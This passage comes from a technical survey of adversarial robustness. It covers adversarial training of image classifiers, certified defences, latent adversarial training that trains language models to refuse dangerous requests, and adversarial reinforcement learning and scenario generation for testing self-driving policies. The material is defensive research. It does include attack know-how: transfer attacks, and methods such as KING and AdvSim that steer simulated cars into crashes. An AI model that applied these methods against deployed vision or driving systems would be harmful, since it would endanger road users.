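The benefit is probably smaller than it appears in the first row, because Wu and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs without early stopping and tested the final weights. Training without early stopping is especially harmful when the network trains on the same 50,000 images in every epoch.

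The quality of generated images can matter more than their number. RobustBench lists three WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with different sets of generated images. Two from 2021 scored 60.7% with one million images and 63.4% with 100 million. The third, from 2023, scored 67.3% with 20 million images from a better diffusion model, and its clean accuracy was about five points higher than the other two networks'. Training settings also differed, so better images may not account for the whole gain.

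### The loss of clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that a conflict between clean and robust accuracy can be inherent in the data. Their example has one strong input and many weak ones. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the strong input equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of 10,000 weak inputs has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 1.

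A single weak input barely helps predict the label. But the average of all the weak inputs has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses its sign is correct 99.9% of the time on clean data. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.06 can move every weak mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn $+1$ into $-1$.

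Other classifiers can't escape the conflict either. If the strong input is correct with probability $p$ and a classifier has a clean accuracy of $1 - \gamma$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't help, since the limit applies even when the distribution is known exactly.

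The argument applies to photographs only if they resemble the example. People recognise most photographs correctly, and a change of 8/255 per pixel rarely affects their judgement, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust on most images. On this view, much of the lost accuracy comes from too little data and imperfect training. In Wu and colleagues' table, clean and robust accuracy rise together as the share of generated images grows, which supports this view.

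A second experiment by Wu and colleagues varied $\beta$, the weight on robustness in the TRADES loss. With 50 million generated images, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, and even accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. The usual value of 6 may be too high when generated data are plentiful.

The loss remains substantial in published networks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

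| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy lost | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 7.6 points | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, overall length 0.5 | 20 | 3.5 points | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 17.5 points | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 8.5 points | 46.7% |

Bunzel compared about half the networks with a related design because no figure for the exact one was available. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points. The ImageNet figure may be too low, because many of the ordinary networks used older training recipes. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet networks has risen, however, from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

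These averages allow a rough estimate of when robustness is worth its cost. Suppose a fraction $a$ of inputs is under attack, an ordinary network fails on all of those, and adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by $g$ but gives robust accuracy $r$. The robust network makes fewer errors overall when

$$a > \frac{g}{g + r}$$

With the mean figures in the table, this threshold is about 12% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 15% for ImageNet and 35% for CIFAR-100. Few applications face that many attacks, so adversarial training is usually justified only if errors under attack are much more harmful than ordinary errors. If they are 100 times as harmful, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls to about 0.14%.

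Combining two networks can also reduce the loss of clean accuracy. MixedNUTS, an entry on RobustBench, mixes the outputs of a robust network and a more accurate ordinary one. Its accuracy is 95.2% on clean images and 69.7% under an adapted attack, but every image must pass through both networks.

### The best current results

The 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues aimed to predict how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its finding that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%. This is partly because some altered images no longer clearly show their original class and fool people too. The 2024 study's largest network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million generated images, was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, with 93.7%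 clean accuracy and 73.7% under AutoAttack.

Wu and colleagues have since reported 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack with ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer with roughly 300 million weights. Most of the gain over their earlier results came from longer training. The same network scored 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000. If an epoch means 50,000 images, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours at their reported speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Their result doesn't appear on RobustBench, and independent confirmation would be useful. But a standard transformer has no component designed to block gradients, so gradient masking is less likely than with MeanSparse.

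Pan and Yao object more broadly to results that rely on huge generated datasets. Hundreds of millions of artificial images blur the boundary between training and test data, since some could closely resemble test images, for example. This may make networks look more robust than they are. Wu and colleagues' network has a clean accuracy one point higher than that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench uses for comparison, but it is much larger and was trained on far more data.

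The highest ImageNet entry on RobustBench that Bunzel lists applies MeanSparse to Swin-L, a large transformer. Its accuracy is 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. The 62.1% may be too high, because adapted attacks erased MeanSparse's gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Of the 30 robust networks in these ImageNet results, 29 used no additional data, generated or otherwise. The training attack can also use few steps. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes a robust Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with three-step PGD.

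### Changes outside the threat model

Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, because the sets of allowed changes can differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Changing every value by the per-value limit of 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the usual length limit of 0.5. But an attacker who stays within that length limit can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the per-value limit. *Auto-ART* therefore tests networks under separate limits on three measures: the largest change to any value, the Euclidean length of the change, and the sum of the absolute changes.

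The network also needs testing at budgets larger than the one used in training, since accuracy can drop sharply just above that level. *Auto-ART* uses five per-pixel budgets between 0.01 and 0.3, or about 3/255 to 77/255. At the upper end, some images may no longer show their original class, so a person should check a sample.

Blur, bad weather and artistic styles change an image far more than a small pixel budget allows. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image networks on such changes and on coloured geometric masks laid over the image. Each tenfold increase in network size was associated with a failure rate 13.4 points lower, compared with 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in training data. Larger networks also tended to have more training data, so the two effects overlap. DINOv2, a family of networks trained on carefully selected, unlabelled images, had the lowest failure rates, so data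 selection also matters.

They also fine-tuned three ordinary 50-layer networks with masks on half of the training images. The networks learned to handle new mask shapes but not new mask colours. Six people who took a similar test on a ten-class subset scored above 93% even with the most opaque masks, so the objects were still recognisable. A team that expects a particular kind of corruption should therefore vary both its colours and its shapes during training, and keep some variants back for testing.

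Physical changes such as tape on a road sign are even harder to cover in tests, because their appearance depends on distance, angle and light. Testers have to photograph altered objects under realistic conditions, or simulate those conditions.

Widespread adversarial training may also help attackers who have no access to the network they want to fool. Awad and colleagues trained 36 network designs on ImageNet with free adversarial training and collected ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. From these they chose four small designs on which to compute adversarial changes, and eight larger designs to attack with them. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the real one and had a budget of 16/255. The table shows the average accuracy of the attacked networks on 2,000 images:

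| Adversarial changes computed on | Attacked network: adversarially trained | Attacked network: ordinarily trained |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinarily trained networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Changes computed on robust networks did more damage than changes computed on non-robust ones, by 35 points when the attacked network was also robust but only 6 points when it was not. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads networks to rely on similar features, which gives them shared weaknesses.

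The table can't show which type of network is safer overall, because the accuracies include images that the networks got wrong even without an attack. This doesn't affect the main finding, because each column compares attacks on the same networks. The effect may be smaller in other settings, since the budget is twice the usual size for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual size for ImageNet, and all the robust networks used free training. Still, a transfer test that uses only ordinary networks as the source can make a robust network look much safer than it is.

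### Certified defences

High accuracy under AutoAttack means only that four attacks failed to find a damaging change, whereas a certified defence comes with a proof that none exists within the budget. One way to get this proof is to limit how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the correct label's lead can shrink by at most $K$ per unit of change to the image, an image with a lead of $m$ is safe against every change smaller than $m/K$. For the linear classifier in the earlier example, $K$ is 3.5, which again gives a limit of about 0.34.

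Deep networks need restricted layers to keep $K$ small, or a method that tracks all possible values through the network, and both usually reduce accuracy. One small certified network on RobustBench has 44.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, its robustness is proven on 32.2% of images and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The best networks without a proof score more than twice as high under AutoAttack. *LipShiFT* (2025) extends certified training to a transformer and tests it against changes with an overall length of at most 36/255, or 0.14, but reports that it doesn't yet match the best certified networks. A certificate also applies only to the threat model it was proven for.

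### Language models

Text can't change by a small amount in the way a pixel can, because replacing even one word is a discrete step. Searching for harmful prompts during training is therefore slow. A faster approach, latent adversarial training, changes the numbers inside the language model instead. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the internal values that the first layers compute from a prompt $x$, and let $f_\theta$ be the remaining layers. Training then solves

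$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

where $y$ is the desired response, for example a refusal to help with a dangerous request. The attack can use gradients, just as PGD does for images. However, some internal changes don't correspond to any possible prompt, and some harmful prompts may produce changes outside the budget. A test therefore needs real text attacks, and developers also have to check that the model still answers harmless requests.

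Zimmerli and colleagues (2025) summarise research that found larger language models are not consistently more robust. At a fixed model size, extra computation currently helps attackers more than defenders. However, larger models gain more from additional defensive training, which may eventually shift the advantage towards defenders.

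## Setting up the contest between a driving policy and its adversary

A driving policy makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The min-max objective for image classifiers scores one input at a time, so researchers restate it for whole drives using reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards by trial and error.

### Driving as a Markov decision process

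A Markov decision process divides a task into time steps, for instance a tenth of a second apart. For driving it has these parts:

- The state $s_t$ describes the scene at step $t$, including the road layout and the position and speed of every road user.
- The action $a_t$ is the ego vehicle's steering and acceleration.
- The transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the chance of each possible next state. It combines the physics of the ego vehicle with the behaviour of other traffic.
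- The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores each step.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.
- The horizon $T$ is the last step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, a network with weights $\theta$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return $R$ of a drive is the discounted sum of its rewards, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Training looks for the weights with the highest expected return:

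$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R], \qquad R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers the starting scenarios and all random choices by the policy and the traffic.

The discount factor affects how early the policy learns to react. Suppose a collision carries a 100-point penalty and happens five seconds, or 50 steps, from now. The penalty lowers the current return by $100 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 60 points, when $\gamma = 0.99$, but by only about half a point when $\gamma = 0.9$. With the lower value, training does little to encourage early braking.

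### Adding the adversary

A two-player Markov game adds an adversary $\nu_\psi(b \mid s)$ with weights $\psi$, which chooses its own action $b_t$ at every step. If the adversary controls another car, $b_t$ is that car's steering and acceleration. The next state now depends on both actions, with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, b_t)$. In a zero-sum game the adversary's reward is $-r$, so it gains exactly what the policy loses:

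$$\max_{\theta} \; \min_{\psi \in \Psi} \; J(\theta, \psi)$$

Here $J(\theta, \psi)$ is the expected return when the policy and the adversary both act, and $\Psi$ is the set of permitted adversaries, which takes the place of the threat model. The maximum and minimum are reversed from the classifier objective because the policy maximizes return, whereas the classifier minimizes loss.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The policy's return at the equilibrium is the minimum it is guaranteed against any adversary in $\Psi$. Exact methods for finding an equilibrium take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions, so practical training only approximates one.

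### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, turned this game into a training method for simulated robots, known as RARL. They wanted robots to keep working when friction or weight differed from the training conditions. Such differences act like extra forces on the robot, so they let an adversary apply forces directly:

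1. Give both players random starting weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulation many times, and update the policy to raise the return.
3. Hold the policy fixed, run the simulation again, and update the adversary to lower the return.
4. Repeat lines 2 and 3 until training converges.

They tested RARL on five tasks in a physics simulator. In HalfCheetah, for example, a two-legged robot runs while the adversary pushes its torso and feet. For each task they trained 50 policies from different random starts and compared them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward of the best policy from each method, with standard deviations, in tests without an adversary:

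| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7% better on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, but about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Its average over all 50 policies was better on all four of these tasks. On Hopper its runs also varied much less, which suggests that part of the benefit came from fewer failed runs.

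Pinto and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The RARL policies performed better against these adversaries, and also when the robot's mass or the ground friction changed in testing. RARL is still in use, for example in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

Driving researchers soon adapted the method. A risk-averse version from 2019 trains several networks to estimate the return and treats their disagreement as a measure of risk. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to braking assistance and cruise control. Its adversary searches for behaviour that breaks a formal safety rule, such as "the gap to the car ahead never falls below the safe distance", instead of maximising a learned reward. Developers therefore have fewer reward functions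 to define and tune.

A more recent version is *Vulnerability-aware and Curiosity-driven Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Policy for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2025), by Cai, Cui and colleagues. They first teach the ego vehicle to drive in ordinary traffic. They then freeze it while another car learns to attack it at intersections, and finally freeze the attacker while the ego vehicle learns to handle the attacks. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because the attacking car also has a reward of its own.

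### What the adversary controls

An adversary can act on what the ego vehicle perceives, on the vehicle itself, or on the traffic around it, and the driving policy learns a different skill in each case.

| The adversary controls | Typical limit | Effect on the right action | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pixels | A budget per pixel value, or the size of a patch | None | To read the scene correctly despite tampering |
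| State estimates | The largest error in a reported position or speed | None, but the policy must allow for error | To keep a margin for faulty perception |
| Forces on the vehicle, or its controls | The largest force or change in steering | The policy must correct its course | To keep control on ice, in crosswinds or with a heavy load |
| Movements of other road users | Physics, the road layout and the traffic prior | It may change completely | To anticipate, give way and evade |

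State estimates are the positions and speeds that the perception software passes to the policy. Suppose the car ahead is 20 metres away and the ego vehicle is closing at 5 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the adversary can shift the distance by 2 metres and the closing speed by 1 metre per second, the policy may receive values of 22 metres and 4 metres per second, which give a time to collision of 5.5 seconds. A policy trained against such errors has to start braking earlier.

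*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) surveys adversaries that act on the vehicle by pushing it, adding noise to its controls, or occasionally taking over the controls. When the adversary adds noise to the controls, the vehicle carries out $a_t + c\,b_t$, where $c$ sets the adversary's strength. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that such an adversary may be unable to imitate large changes in mass or friction.

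### Training driving networks on altered pixels

Pixel attacks matter most for end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images into a planned path. Two widely tested examples, UniAD and VAD, have modules for tasks such as detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning, all trained together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) adapted adversarial training to these networks and describe their work as the first of its kind. Attacking each module through its own loss may barely change the final plan, so their method uses the overall loss to guide the adversarial noise it adds to every module's input. It also adjusts the weight of each module's loss during training.

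Tests on recorded drives can't show whether a bad plan would have led to a crash, and *AD$^2$* (2026) points out that few researchers have studied attacks on end-to-end driving in closed loop.

Later work on driving perception has found only small benefits or turned to other defences. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tested lane-detection networks on misleading road scenes. Several general methods, including PGD training, each improved accuracy by less than 1.5%, while the benchmark's own method improved it by 4.23%. The shadows and reflections in these scenes are not small pixel changes, so they fall outside PGD training's threat model.

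Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, consider adversarial training impractical for large driving models that combine images with language, because it takes too much computation and lowers performance on unaltered inputs. Their system instead detects attacks while the vehicle is driving, masks suspicious patches in grey and adds corrective text to the model's instructions. They report a 4.89% improvement in overall scores on a driving benchmark. *Off the Rails* (2026) shows that newer planners, which use a generative model to produce the path, are also vulnerable to altered camera images.

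Even perfect robustness to pixel attacks would not prepare a policy for a car that cuts in. Pixel attacks alter the image slightly without changing the road scene or the correct path, so the network learns from them to keep its plan. When a car cuts in, the scene itself changes, and the network has to brake or move over.

Ordinary end-to-end networks have trouble with this. In one case from *Challenger* (2025), a car suddenly cut in from the left lane and UniAD did not adjust its path, probably because such manoeuvres are rare in its training data. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), the released versions of UniAD and VAD scored above 0.8 out of 1 in ordinary closed-loop traffic, but much lower when other vehicles behaved adversarially. To train a policy against such vehicles, an adversary has to control them.

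### From pixel changes to traffic movements

Moving another car by two metres may be harmless on an empty road but cause a crash in a narrow lane, so no single number can limit the adversary in traffic as the pixel budget does for images. Researchers instead define $\Psi$ through several limits, such as possible accelerations, the edges of the road and similarity to ordinary traffic. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) criticises earlier work for assuming that someone has already tuned this set well. If the set contains unrealistically hard situations, the policy prepares for those instead of realistic ones.

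The reward replaces the label, since the simulator can score whatever the policy does. But a low reward doesn't show whether a better action was available, so someone has to check separately that the scenario is solvable.

An attack on pixels also gets its gradient from a single backward pass through the network. Most physics simulators have no usable gradient, and a gradient that passes through hundreds of time steps is hard to compute reliably. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient from the results of $N$ simulated drives instead:

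$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - \bar{R}) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

$R_i$ is the return of drive $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average return. The update makes actions from above-average drives more likely and actions from below-average drives less likely. If one drive brakes in time and scores 8 while another crashes and scores $-100$, the average is $-46$, so their actions get weights of $+54$ and $-54$. The adversary uses the same formula for its own actions with the signs reversed.

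This estimate is noisy and takes a lot of simulation. A 20-second drive with ten decisions per second needs 200 passes through the policy to produce a single return, whereas PGD-7 trains on an image with eight passes. Common algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limit how far each update can move the policy, so that a few unusual drives don't ruin it.

Images are also independent, so the training program can shuffle them and attack each one separately. In a drive, the scene at second five depends on everything both players did before, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the whole drive becomes the training example. Old drives lose their value once either player changes, so the training program has to keep simulating new ones.

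A crash eight seconds into a scenario may result from a failure to slow down three seconds earlier. To assign credit to earlier decisions, many methods train a value function, a network that estimates the remaining return from any state. While PGD builds a new attack for every image, a learned adversary reuses the same weights in every scenario. This saves computation, but the adversary may miss the worst behaviour in a particular scene.

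### Cycles and overpowering adversaries

Alternating updates can go round in circles. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane and a car in the left or right lane may cut in. The ego vehicle can keep to the right of its lane, keep to the left, or slow down, with these returns:

| Ego vehicle | Cut-in from the left | Cut-in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps right | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps left | 0 | 1 |
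| Slows down | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the adversary always attacks from the left, keeping right is best. The adversary then learns to attack from the right, the policy switches to keeping left, and the adversary returns to the left. Slowing down is the only action that guarantees a reward above zero, but the policy never learns it because some other action always earns 1 against the current adversary.

Vinitsky and colleagues give a similar example of a robot walking in wind from the north or south. They attribute the problem to using a single adversary, since a game may have no equilibrium in which each player follows one fixed policy. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that RARL can be unstable even in linear quadratic control, one of the simplest control problems.

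An adversary that is too strong stops the policy from learning. If every drive ends in the same unavoidable crash, every $R_i$ equals $\bar{R}$ and the gradient estimate is zero. Mei, Nie and colleagues warn in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) that such scenarios can also make the policy overly cautious. Pinto and colleagues had already found that very large forces made training unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the adversary may learn faster than the policy.

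The adversary can also keep repeating one successful attack, a problem called mode collapse. The policy then learns to handle that attack and little else.

The training curve doesn't reliably reveal these problems. A high return may mean that the policy is robust or that the adversary is weak, and a low return is ambiguous in the same way. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose their training settings by testing policies on separate tasks with altered mass and friction.

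### Keeping the contest stable

One remedy is to train against several adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues start with a population of randomly initialised adversaries and pick one at random for each run. The policy learns from every run, while each adversary learns only from the runs it is picked for. In the cut-in example, with one attacker on each side in the population, keeping left or right has an average return of 0.5 and slowing down has 0.8, so the policy now learns to slow down.

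On three simulated robots, training against a population of adversaries gave more robust policies than training against a single one. It did about as well as domain randomisation, in which training uses random values for quantities such as friction, drawn from ranges a developer chooses. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) found that in two simple games, new attackers needed more training to beat a policy that had faced a larger population. But with more adversaries, each gets a smaller share of the simulation time.

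A population helps only if its members behave differently, and Vinitsky and colleagues rely on chance to make them differ. Cai and colleagues instead give their attacker an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. They measure unfamiliarity with two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to predict the first network's output. The prediction error is large in situations that the second network has rarely been trained on.

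Limiting the adversary's strength can keep it from overpowering the policy. The simplest way is to set a maximum force or a small value of $c$. *Taming the Adversary* divides the total damage by the sum of the squared disturbances, so doubling every disturbance raises the adversary's score only if it more than quadruples the damage. Reddi and colleagues make the adversary partly random and reduce the randomness as the policy improves. They report better performance and robustness than RARL on simulated walking and navigation tasks.

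For traffic, the most useful limit is a penalty for leaving the traffic prior. Let $y$ be a possible movement of the other car, $p(y)$ its probability in ordinary traffic, and $J(\theta, y)$ the ego vehicle's expected return if it happens. The adversary chooses a distribution $q$ over movements to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[-J(\theta, y)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best choice has an exact form, which *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* uses as the target for its adversary:

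$$q^*(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{-J(\theta, y)/\kappa}$$

Each movement keeps its ordinary probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with the damage it does. The table works this out for three movements with invented returns:

| Movement of the other car | Ordinary probability | Return | $\kappa = 5$ | $\kappa = 2$ | $\kappa = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 99% | 10 | 93% | 40% | under 0.01% |
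| Cuts in closely | 1% | 0 | 7% | 60% | 31% |
| Swerves head-on into the ego vehicle | 0.0001% | −5 | 0.002% | 0.07% | 69% |

With $\kappa = 2$, the policy meets a dangerous but realistic cut-in on most drives, whereas with $\kappa = 0.5$ it trains mostly on a swerve that almost never happens in real traffic and may be impossible to avoid. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer who changes the collision penalty has to tune $\kappa$ again. The method also depends on the quality of the traffic prior. If the prior gives a real manoeuvre almost no probability, the adversary will rarely use it, however dangerous.

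## Generating dangerous traffic scenarios

An adversary must find specific movements for other road users that lower the ego vehicle's return. It can adjust one trajectory until the driving system fails, learn a general attack policy, steer a model of ordinary traffic towards danger, or build on a proposal from a language model. These approaches differ in what they need from the simulator and in how their scenarios can be unrealistic.

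### Adjusting a trajectory by trial and error

The simplest approach takes a recorded scene, changes how one car moves, runs the driving system, and keeps the change that makes it drive worst. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, did this for systems that rely on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The attacking car follows a kinematic bicycle model, which reduces a car to one steered front wheel and one rear wheel, so it can't slide sideways or turn on the spot. The search goes as follows:

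1. Pick a car that could reach the ego vehicle.
2. Propose an acceleration and a change of steering for each time step, and compute the resulting trajectory.
3. Replace it with the nearest trajectory from a prepared set, in which the car hits no other road user and stays clear of the ego vehicle's recorded path.
4. Update the lidar data to match, run the driving system and score its plan. The score rises with collisions and with distance from the human driver's path.
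5. Use the scores so far to choose the next proposal, and repeat from line 2.

Line 3 keeps the scenario solvable, because the recorded human drive still avoids a collision. That drive also serves as the correct answer for training.

This kind of search needs only a score from each run, so it works with any driving system, but it needs many runs. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to earlier scores to choose the next run. It took 75 runs and about four GPU minutes, while a genetic algorithm took 1,600 runs and 80 GPU minutes and caused fewer collisions.

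Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems on scenes from North American cities. On average, the attacks raised the share of plans that led to a collision within five seconds from 13.9% to 32.8%. Using more attacking cars at once did little to increase collisions. For P3, a planner that predicts which areas other road users will occupy, the collision rate rose from 32.0% with one attacking car to 33.5% with two, then fell to 26.9% with five, probably because the search had too many possibilities to cover.

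They then retrained P3 in two ways:

| Training of P3 | Collisions in original scenes | Collisions in adversarial scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Standard, then difficult recorded scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| With AdvSim scenes added | 7.3% | 17.7% |

Using difficult recorded scenes without an adversary produced 10.9 of the 14.3 points of improvement. A team with a large driving archive should therefore try selecting difficult scenes first.

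The test was also open loop. The system produced a five-second plan from one second of lidar data, and the evaluation carried out that plan without revision. A vehicle that replans continually might avoid some of these collisions.

### Following gradients through a vehicle model

Trial and error gives no information about which steering or acceleration command brought the cars closer together. Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, obtained it by backpropagation. Their simulator, the open-source CARLA, provides no gradients for its physics, so they used the bicycle model as a stand-in. The method minimises this cost over the commands of all attacking cars:

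$$C = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d_t^{\,i} \;-\; \lambda \min(d_{\text{adv}}, \tau) \;+\; \gamma\, \Phi_{\text{road}}$$

Here $d_t^{\,i}$ is the distance between the ego vehicle and attacking car $i$ at step $t$, so the first term draws the closest attacker towards the ego vehicle. The second term keeps attacking cars at least $\tau$ apart, where $d_{\text{adv}}$ is the smallest gap between any two of them. The term $\Phi_{\text{road}}$ grows as attacking cars approach the edge of the road, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

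The gradient accounts for how much each command affects a car's later position. Suppose a car on a straight road is simulated at four steps per second, as in KING, and its speed changes by $0.25a$ and its position by $0.25v$ at each step. An extra 1 m/s² of braking at the first step leaves the car 0.44 metres further back after two seconds, compared with only 0.06 metres for the same braking at the seventh step. If the ego vehicle is behind, the gradient therefore favours early braking. One backward pass computes the effects of all the commands at once.

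The full gradient would also include the ego vehicle's reaction, which requires backpropagation through its policy and through the code that draws its view of the scene. KING simulates the reaction but leaves it out of the gradient:

1. Start from ordinary traffic, which a rule-based driver controls.
2. Simulate 20 seconds in closed loop with the policy under attack.
3. Stop successfully if the ego vehicle collides with an attacking car. Stop unsuccessfully if an attacking car leaves the road or hits another one.
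4. Otherwise compute $C$, backpropagate it through the bicycle model, adjust the commands and return to line 2.

Hanselmann and colleagues compared search methods on 80 routes with one, two or four attacking cars, allowing three minutes of GPU time per route. They attacked AIM-BEV, a policy that was trained to imitate the rule-based driver and takes a top-down map of the scene as input.

| Search method | Scenarios with a collision | Seconds per iteration |
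|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 1.38 |
| CMA-ES (an evolutionary method) | 68.3% | 1.40 |
| KING with the full gradient | 75.8% | 3.27 |
| KING | 82.5% | 1.90 |

Many of these scenarios were easy to make dangerous, since random search did almost as well as CMA-ES, the best method without gradients. KING took about as long as CMA-ES to find collisions in half of the scenarios, and its advantage was in the harder ones. KING also worked on TransFuser, a network that drives from camera and lidar data, even though gradients can't be computed through CARLA's graphics. TransFuser collided in at least 80% of scenarios with four attacking cars.

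For training, Hanselmann and colleagues had the rule-based driver, which has access to the exact state of the simulation, attempt each scenario. It failed in about 20%. They kept about 300 scenarios in which it succeeded, set aside a fifth for testing, and fine-tuned AIM-BEV to imitate the rule-based driver in the rest. They also tested AIM-BEV on 82 routes through busy intersections with hand-written scenarios. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions.

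| Fine-tuning data | Collisions, new KING scenarios | Collisions, hand-written scenarios | Driving score, hand-written scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 86.7 |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% | 86.9 |
| KING scenarios | 28.6% | 6.1% | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 90.2 |

The first row is 100% because the test set consists of scenarios in which this policy crashed. More ordinary training removed almost half of those crashes without teaching the policy anything about danger. The attacking cars replay fixed trajectories in the test, so a policy that drives slightly differently may avoid them by chance. The fair comparison is therefore between 57.1% and 28.6%. The hand-written scenarios are better evidence because KING wasn't used to create them. In those scenarios, the number of routes with a collision fell from about 14 to about 7 out of 82.

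KING typically fails by generating unusual driving, because its objective doesn't account for how people usually drive. An attacking car can swerve into oncoming traffic or stop between two lanes, as long as it stays on the road.

*SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a recent variant, has the same limitation. It adds a term for the speed difference between the ego vehicle and the attacker. The paper reports a success rate 2% higher than KING's, but the evidence for an improvement is weak. With one attacking car, SAGA succeeded in 86.25% of scenarios, the same figure that Hanselmann and colleagues published for KING.

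The claim that SAGA produces greater variety is also doubtful. Its collisions fall into ten types, and one of them, a side collision on a curved road, accounts for 52.11%. Wang and colleagues report a Shannon entropy of 2.84 bits for the collision types, where a higher value means a more even spread. But the entropy of ten types can't exceed 2.52 bits when one has a 52.11% share, so the two figures can't describe the same set of collisions. The signs in SAGA's cost are also worth checking before reimplementing it, because the printed formula rewards attacking cars for approaching each other.

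To reduce unrealistic driving, STRIVE (Rempe et al., 2022) uses a traffic model, trained on recorded driving, that turns a short list of numbers into a trajectory. The search adjusts those numbers instead of the steering and acceleration, so the trajectory stays close to movements that are likely under the model.

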